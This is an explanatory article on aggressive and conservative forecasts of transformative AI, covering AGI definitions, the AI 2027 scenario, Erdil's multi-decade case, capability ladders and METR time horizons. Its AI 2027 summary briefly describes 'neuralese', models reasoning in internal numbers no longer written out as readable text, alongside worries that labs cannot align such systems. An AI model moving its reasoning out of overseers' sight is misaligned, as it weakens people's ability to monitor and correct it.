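# Aggressive and conservative forecasts of transformative AI, and the stages between narrow tools and general intelligence

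## What is being forecast and how to read a date

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human life about as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. As of December 2026, some forecasters expect the decisive steps in 2027 or soon after, while others expect them in the 2040s or later. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about technology and the economy. Some of it arises because forecasters often date different events and reduce their uncertainty to a single year in different ways, so two people who agree on nearly everything about the technology can still publish dates ten years apart.

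### The events that forecasters date

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. BlueDot (2025), which teaches courses on AI safety, gives two examples from Google DeepMind: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each surpasses people at its task but can do nothing else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. That definition is too vague to date a forecast by, and the more precise ones differ. OpenAI uses an economic definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological one, which requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human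 cognition, weights them equally, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what is learned.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a much more demanding definition. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could match a well-educated adult in every respect and still fall well short of this standard.

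*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines how much the choice of definition matters. It tests the claim that current systems already are AGI, because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only the family that counts task performance supported the claim. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, the psychological definition and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date. The disagreement between the definitions should last longer, because they measure different things.

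Transformative AI is a term about effects. Holden Karnofsky set it out in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, when that foundation was about to make AI risk a major priority for its grants. The short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

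- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. They tend to imagine something milder than it describes. The comparison with the industrial revolution is literal, so a technology on the scale of the smartphone would not qualify.

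The two definitions can also be met at different times. The job test in the longer definition depends on what AI systems are *capable* of, while the short definition requires the transition itself to happen. Someone who expects capable systems soon but slow adoption could give an early date under the longer definition and a date decades later under the short one.

Superintelligence is the most demanding of these terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

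Under these definitions, a system can be transformative without being AGI. Suppose a system reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments so well that technology advances as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, but it retains nothing from one conversation to the next and cannot follow the plot of a film. It meets Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI, and he gives a research system of this kind as an illustration. But it would lose marks on memory and visual tasks, so Hendrycks and colleagues would not count it as AGI. A system with a perfect score on their test might also fail to be transformative, if it cost so much to run that few people used it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effect.

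### Early or late, hopeful or fearful

From here on, an aggressive forecast is one that gives an early date. A conservative forecast gives a late one, either because the forecaster thinks capable AI is far off or because they think its effects will follow slowly. Neither term implies a view on whether the outcome will be good.

The more familiar labels, "optimistic" and "pessimistic", are confusing because many of those who expect transformative AI soonest are the most afraid of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published some of the earliest current forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and in the same post called it incredibly urgent to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. They do not think companies are on course to align such systems, meaning to make them reliably pursue what their developers intend. Others who expect it soon are hopeful. BlueDot's survey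 of the debate includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2025 expected very powerful AI within two or three years and wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could transform research.

People who make cautious forecasts can still be worried about the risks. In 2016 Karnofsky said only that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was "at least 10%", but he thought that was enough to justify a major programme on its risks.

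### Median, mode and the long tail

A forecast of this kind is a spread of probability over many years, and any single date is a summary of it. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The *mode* is the most likely year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 17% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 39% over later decades. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen that year. The median is near the end of 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

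Forecasts of AI usually have a long tail towards later dates. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a review of one scenario's early predictions, explained why. Reaching advanced AI takes a number of steps, and a step that should take six months can finish at most six months early but can overrun by years. If a forecaster adds up the most likely duration of each step, the total will probably be too short. Another commenter compared this to a picture in which every pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black. The single most likely picture is entirely black, but almost any picture produced this way will be about half white.

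Limits on money and chips may lengthen the tail of a forecast further. BlueDot argues that computing clusters could cost $1 trillion by about 2030, which is probably near the limit of what the US economy could sustain. If AGI has not arrived by then, growth in computing power should slow, and the chance of AGI in each following year should begin to fall. On that view, someone can think AGI is quite likely in 2029 and still treat 2060 as a real possibility.

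### The case of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), led to public confusion about how to read a forecast date. It presents a detailed scenario in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by that December. Many readers understandably assumed that the title gave the date its writers expected.

Scott Alexander, one of the writers, announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the decisive acceleration was 2027 when the work began, but it had slipped to 2028 by publication. The team kept the 2027 date because it was still the single year he thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as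 roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning it moves faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team thought possible.

The scenario describes the leap during 2027, from competent research engineer to better than any human at everything, as "roughly our median guess". The phrase seems to refer to the pace of the leap, but a reader could easily take it to refer to the date. In November 2025 the group added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were somewhat later. Some ambiguity remained after the note. In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team had tried to write down what was most likely on the big questions, and added that one could debate whether, for the timeline, this meant the median or the mode.

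Then the group's dates moved. A new model, which it published in December 2025, pointed to later years, and newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* reported a postponement. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), these articles set the old mode beside the new model's output at median settings. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, though the settings were Lifland's. Comparing medians for AGI with medians for AGI gives a cleaner picture:

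| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

So Kokotajlo did postpone his forecast by roughly two and a half years, and Lifland by roughly three and a half, but the newspapers got the starting point wrong.

In April 2025, two versions of a model from Lifland's group gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human programmers in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Lifland distrusted the model somewhat and put his own median for that milestone at 2030, with AGI a year later. Three or four dates from one forecaster were therefore circulating that month, all accurately reported. A date is of little use unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to, whether it is a median or a mode, and whether it comes straight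 from a model or from the forecaster's overall judgment.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Forecasters also differ on whether to allow for governments or companies deliberately delaying AI. Until recently, the AI Futures Project's supporting documents implied that its forecasts made some allowance for delay, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, resolved this inconsistency. The group's dates now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

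Assumptions about government intervention can move a forecast by a decade, even when the assumptions about the technology are the same. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the same scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. Forecasts that assume no intervention are also harder to check afterwards. If governments do intervene and superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2030, that will not show whether the 2030 forecast was right or wrong.

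### How current systems come about

Most forecasts start from the methods used to build today's leading AI systems, which are large neural networks. A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output.

Its training begins with *pretraining*. The network predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more probable. *AI 2027* gives the example of a network learning to produce "you" after "Pleased to meet". Because knowledge helps with prediction, training on roughly an internet's worth of text stores a great deal of knowledge in the weights. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions.

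In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It works best where success is easy to verify, such as by checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests. BlueDot gives this as one reason recent models have improved especially fast at mathematics and coding, and sceptics cite it as a reason to doubt that those gains will carry over to messier work.

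Developers can also use more computation when a model runs, often called *test-time compute*. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and it or another program picks the best. The weights stay the same, but each answer costs more. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) as drivers of progress. In March 2025 he had predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he judged that they had so far.

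Forecasters want one quantity that captures improvement in both hardware and methods, and the usual choice is *effective compute*:

effective compute = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute doubles if twice as many chips run for the same time, or if a better training method reaches the same ability with half the computation. The factors multiply, so if computing power grew fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold (again invented numbers), effective compute would grow twelvefold. *AI 2027* attributed about half of AI progress as of 2025 to better algorithms.

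The awkward part is "the same ability". Nobody can say that a method is twice as efficient without first choosing a measure of what the system can do, and a method might double efficiency at coding while doing much less for conversation. The AI Futures Project now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its model assumes that

index score = a + b × log(effective compute)

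where a and b are constants, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the group set the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. It also called the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". That seems right, given how much of a system's performance now depends on computation at the time of use. Effective compute is a handy unit for extrapolation, and forecasts that rely on it inherit the weaknesses of whatever benchmarks sit underneath.

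### The two positions

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the aggressive position, which he does not hold. In this view, AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and the resulting feedback loop will speed up progress dramatically. Systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow and remake the world much faster than electricity or the internet did, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

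The more careful conservatives accept that AI is improving fast and that nothing in principle stops machines from doing what people do. But Williams, who leans this way, says they expect a slower feedback loop, patchier and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual social change, in some versions because institutions set the pace. He admits that none of the arguments is decisive. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones still cited 2047 for expert opinion, the median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, before most of the progress on which the aggressive forecasters now rely.

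## The stages from narrow tools to general intelligence

The path from narrow AI to AGI can usefully be divided into six stages: task-specific tools, general assistants, agents, systems that learn on the job, automated AI research, and general intelligence. Aggressive and conservative forecasters can both use this list, but they disagree about how quickly one stage leads to the next and whether AI has to go through the stages in this order.

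### How far AI has come

Task-specific tools are narrow AI systems. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. AI surpassed people at some of these narrow tasks long ago.

A general assistant can respond to almost any written request, including many that its developers never thought of. ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in 2022, is the best-known example. The user still decides what to ask for at each step and what to do with the answer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers judged AI output on thousands of tasks from the labour market. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

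An agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads a program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. By 2026, agents had become very good at some work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes them completing huge software engineering projects when a computer can easily check the result. They are weaker at managing real-world operations. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork for a real café and shop, but it still lists complex real-world tasks among the key gaps.

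A system that learns on the job improves with practice and retains the improvement, as a new employee does. ChatGPT's memory feature is a partial version of this. It saves notes about a user and supplies them in later conversations, but the underlying model's weights don't change. It is hard to judge how much progress AI has made towards full on-the-job learning.

At the next stage, AI does the work of improving AI, from writing the code to choosing the experiments. By late 2026 companies had automated part of this work, but they all still needed human researchers. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI roughly doubled how fast engineers at leading AI companies coded.

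Even people at the aggressive end of the debate thought general intelligence, the last stage, still lay ahead. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 when he appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Several organisations have published their own sets of stages. The most detailed is in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers.

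Performance has five levels. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th, a Virtuoso one the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The comparison group for each task includes only people who have the relevant skill, such as adults who are literate and fluent in English for a task in written English. A revision in September 2025 renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".

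A system's range is either narrow or general, so each performance level appears twice. AlphaFold is Superhuman Narrow AI. A general system gets the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, and those must include learning new skills. ChatGPT in 2023 was Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but did most other tasks less well.

Morris and colleagues place agency on a separate scale of autonomy rather than among these stages. The scale runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous AI. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant, and they might sensibly use a very capable system only as a consultant.

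The framework's weakness is measurement. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They suspected that the share would be very high but below 100%, which is much stricter than "most". Aguilera Briones adds that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the company that wrote the framework. The split between narrow and general is also crude. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

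Google DeepMind has since tried to fill the measurement gap. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing AI and people on the same unpublished tasks and reporting a profile that shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Their human sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a system could look better against it than against the skilled adults of the original levels. The proposal is still a plan, and they found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

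### OpenAI's levels and the AI Futures Project's milestones

OpenAI's five-level ladder became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown it to employees. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to Quartz, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent can act on a user's behalf for several days. An innovator helps to develop inventions, and AI at the top level does the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

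These levels describe kinds of work but don't specify how well or how reliably a system must do it. Axios suggested that AI companies might just be swapping one set of vague terms for another, and the complaint seems fair, since "human-level problem-solving" is about as hard to define as AGI.

The AI Futures Project starts much higher up and concentrates on a single industry. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out three main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

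- Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The group's later wording turns this into a choice: the company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the company's AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete. Besides coding it needs *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning the right things from them.
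- TED-AI, the group's standard for AGI, extends top-expert performance from AI research to nearly all other cognitive work.

The group defines superintelligence, the stage after TED-AI, as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. AC and SAR are easier to check than most definitions in this field because they refer to what a company could manage without. TED-AI is shakier, since the group admits that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

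The three ladders line up with the six stages like this:

| Stage | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific tools | Narrow AI, Emerging to Superhuman | No level | No milestone |
| General assistants | Emerging AGI | Chatbots, then reasoners | No milestone |
| Agents | Separate autonomy scale | Agents | No milestone |
| Systems that learn on the job | Part of what "general" means | No level | No milestone |
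| Automated AI research | No level | Innovators, in part | AC, then SAR |
| General intelligence | Competent AGI and above | Organizations is the closest | TED-AI, then superintelligence |

Two of the three leave out learning on the job. The bottom row also covers a very wide range, from Competent AGI, which has to match the median skilled adult at most tasks, to TED-AI, which has to match the world's best at nearly everything.

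### One model on all three

Different scales of AI progress place Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model in use by August 2026, at very different stages. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

A model that is good at choosing experiments can "aid in invention", which is all that level 4 of OpenAI's ladder requires. The published wording does not require the system to invent things by itself, though someone who reads "innovator" that way would want more evidence.

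On Google DeepMind's ladder, the same model is either Emerging or Competent, and nobody can say which because there is no agreed set of tasks to test it on. It handles far more tasks at a professional standard than the models of 2023 did, but Competent AGI must do so across most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

AI has not reached the AI Futures Project's first milestone, the automated coder (AC). Kokotajlo guessed that AC would correspond to AI making engineers about 20 times faster at coding. In August, he estimated the speedup at two times.

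So a single model is near the top of one scale, near the bottom of another and below the first level of the third. The three scales measure what kind of work an AI can contribute to, how many skilled people it outperforms, and whether a company still needs its human staff. A claim that AI has reached "level 4 of 5" means little without the name of the scale.

### The aggressive pathway: "AI 2027"

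*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company where each AI system helps build the next. The scenario measures this help as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

In 2025 agents are impressive but unreliable. They can order a burrito or spend half an hour researching a question, but they also bungle tasks in funny ways. OpenBrain builds enormous datacentres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to pull ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. This decision leads to almost everything that follows. By early 2026 its new model, Agent-1, has raised the multiplier to 1.5. Late in 2026 the company releases a version that costs a tenth as much, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

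Agent-1 then helps to train Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027 and never really finishes training, because OpenBrain updates its weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best humans at building and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain. The multiplier reaches 3. In February China steals the model's weights, which narrows OpenBrain's lead and makes both governments less willing to slow down.

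March 2027 brings the turning point. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to make two breakthroughs in how AI thinks and learns:

- *Neuralese* lets a model pass its internal numbers from one step of reasoning to the next without first writing its thoughts out as text. This could carry over a thousand times more information.
- *Iterated distillation and amplification* is a way for a model to teach itself. OpenBrain lets the model think for a long time, use tools or consult other copies, so that it produces better work at great expense. It then trains a new model to get the same results quickly and cheaply, and repeats the process. AlphaGo improved in a similar way, but this method long worked only where answers were easy to check. In the scenario, models have become good enough judges of subjective work for it to spread.

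The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier only rises to 4, because experiments still take time and computing power, and because Agent-3's research taste lags behind its coding. OpenBrain uses this workforce to build training exercises for Agent-3's weaker skills. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the multiplier reaches 25. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year, with a multiplier of 2,000. An autumn vote on whether to slow down leads to the scenario's two endings. Astral Codex Ten has AI automating most of the economy by about 2029.

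In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled why Kokotajlo expected such fast progress when the project began. AI already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly needed to train it to be good at those. If that is the only weakness separating current models from skilled engineers, it is reasonable to guess that models will catch up in a few years.

The AI 2027 scenario also depends on some luck in research. When it came out, no leading company was known to be using neuralese in its best models, and AI 2027 guesses that the gains did not yet justify the cost of training that way. It adds that a different advance could play the same role. It also says the leap during 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If it were five times slower, that year's progress would take until the early 2030s.

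The group has since moved its dates for the pivotal step both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The conservative pathway: Erdil's multi-decade case

About three weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, published a very different view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). His median for AI that can do all remote work was about 20 years away, or roughly 2045. He noted that most people would find even that aggressive.

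He first objects to the idea that progress has been so fast that little can be left to do. He asks what quantity this idea extrapolates. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and "impressiveness" is not a quantity. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, because it reflects what customers will pay AI to do.

His calculation starts with American wages. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to some $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the global figure might be $30 trillion. He cuts that to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then calculates that the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach that level in seven to eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

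Erdil thinks revenue growth will slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, ten times in all, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's growth since early 2023 looked closer to linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, which he considers much too pessimistic. He settles on a forecast in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling and revenue takes decades to reach $20 trillion. That rate of slowdown is a judgment call, and he admits that his date depends on it. He gave about a 30% chance to full automation of remote work within ten years, the result if growth doesn't slow.

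Aggressive forecasters reply that growth will speed up once AI can do AI research. Erdil doubts this will happen before AI has automated much of the economy. A researcher's job involves a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting results, so he sees no reason why it should be much easier to automate than remote work in general. AI research also needs experiments and real-world data, and shortages of both would soon limit what a vast amount of extra thinking could achieve. Many important software advances work only at large scale, so better ideas cannot fully replace more chips.

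His last argument, about speed and cost, draws on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, are often the hardest for machines. These skills were refined over a very long period of evolution. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil puts the advantage at about a thousand times for translation and less than ten times for the multi-step work of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on more of what human brains do well. In that case, a workforce like Agent-3's, thinking 30 times faster than people, would be a long way off.

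Erdil and *AI 2027* therefore put the same two events in opposite orders. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and the rest of the economy follows. In Erdil's account, AI spreads through the economy first, and AI progress accelerates only after the extra output pays for more chips and data.

Erdil has since moved towards earlier dates. Patel reports that in November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. That is at least five years earlier than his previous forecast implied, since full automation is presumably no easier than automating remote work. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In 2025 Erdil had put the chance of a tenfold acceleration from better software alone at only about 10% over a decade. These events differ, but he clearly takes the aggressive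 pathway more seriously than he did.

Some of the revenue evidence also counts against Erdil. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. But Anthropic is only one company and started small, and the forecasters expected its growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. Erdil's case requires only that the slowdown arrive well before AI earns trillions.

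### Many services, no single agent

Both pathways end with something like a digital worker that can do any job. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned that outcome in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and proposed an alternative he called Comprehensive AI Services.

Drexler starts from how people develop technology. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as preparing data and designing, training and testing a model. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each improvement speeds up the others. This creates a feedback loop like the one in *AI 2027*, but across a whole industry of tools rather than within a single system that rewrites itself. The industry can then produce a new service whenever somebody wants one. Its services become comprehensive when they cover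 everything people might ask for, including the development of further services.

Suppose a company wants a new drug. One service searches the literature, another proposes molecules, a third predicts their side effects, and others plan the trials and draft the application to the regulator. Each has a limited task and stops when it is done. Together they could do what a superintelligent chemist would do, although none of them has a long-term goal or knows much outside its own field. Drexler argued that people would not need to build general agents, and that this made the safety problem more manageable. He did not deny that they could build them.

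The obvious difficulty is coordinating the services, because deciding which to call, noticing when their results conflict and changing the plan takes demanding general skill. Human managers would slow everything down, and an AI that did this work would begin to look like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Companies have also taken a different route since 2019, because they found it cheaper to train one broad model and adapt it to many jobs than to build a separate system for each.

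Drexler's idea holds up better as a description of how people use these models. A coding agent that calls a search tool, a test program and several copies of itself is a collection of services behind one interface. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI with all its built-in tools, because the model is increasingly hard to isolate from them. Tested this way, a well-organised set of narrow services could have the same profile as a single general mind. Drexler's route could therefore lead to AGI by some definitions, and it could transform the economy without agreement that AGI had arrived.

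### Whether the stages come in order

AI abilities are very uneven by human standards, so a system can reach one stage before it has mastered the previous one. *AI 2027* predicts this unevenness in Agent-1, which knows more facts than any human but struggles with a video game it has not played before. It compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

The forecasts in Redwood Research's post suggest that AI could do years' worth of one kind of work and still be unable to replace AI researchers. The writer expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at certain software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. Yet he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

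By contrast, Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress looked more like a "rising tide", with steady gains across many tasks at once, than "crashing waves". In the latter pattern, AI would suddenly master one small group of tasks while barely improving at others. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. But their standard is work of minimally sufficient quality, and text-based tasks leave out much of the work done in a café or a laboratory. Progress may well be smooth across ordinary office work but very uneven at the extremes.

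Because AI capabilities are uneven, AI can reach a later stage before completing an earlier one. The AI Futures Project's model goes from automated coding to automated research taste, but Claude Opus 5 seems to have reached expert taste on some tasks while companies still need human programmers. If that also holds for tasks that are harder to check, the step from automated coder (AC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) should be short, because AI will already have much of the necessary skill when AC arrives. AI could also take over AI research before it can learn on the job, and then work out how to do that itself. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo named continual learning as one of two limits on current methods that he found especially plausible. That limit would be much less serious if automated researchers could remove it.

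The order in which a system acquires abilities also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system may be dangerous if it acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

Uneven abilities help the aggressive case only if AI research depends mostly on what AI does best. General intelligence requires more breadth, since a serious weakness in any one of the ten faculties would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can. In *AI 2027*, AI overcomes its weaknesses because two strong skills, coding and research taste, lead to improvements in all the others. Erdil argues that a researcher's job is full of the messy work at which AI is weakest, so the weak skills hold back research too. 80,000 Hours lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

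## From tools to agents, measured by task length

The *time horizon* is the best-known measure of AI's progress from answering requests to finishing whole projects. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long skilled people take. The tasks are mostly clean ones whose results a computer can check, so much of the dispute is about what time horizons imply for messier work.

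### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR times people doing it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average less affected by one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example of an eight-hour task in which a programmer must write custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions, without breaking the program's existing functions.

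METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and runs each one six times. AI fails more often on long tasks than on short ones. METR fits a curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length so that every doubling of length counts as an equal step:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β is larger when success falls more steeply with length. When t equals h, the success rate is exactly one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

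horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported the 80% figure as 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, and with that value the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed about a quarter of the time on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. An AI that succeeds at one usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem, than solving a long list of separate problems.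 A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### The trend since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, could only do software tasks that take a person about two seconds. METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the leading 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since then. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time did not change, but recent progress looked much faster:

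| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

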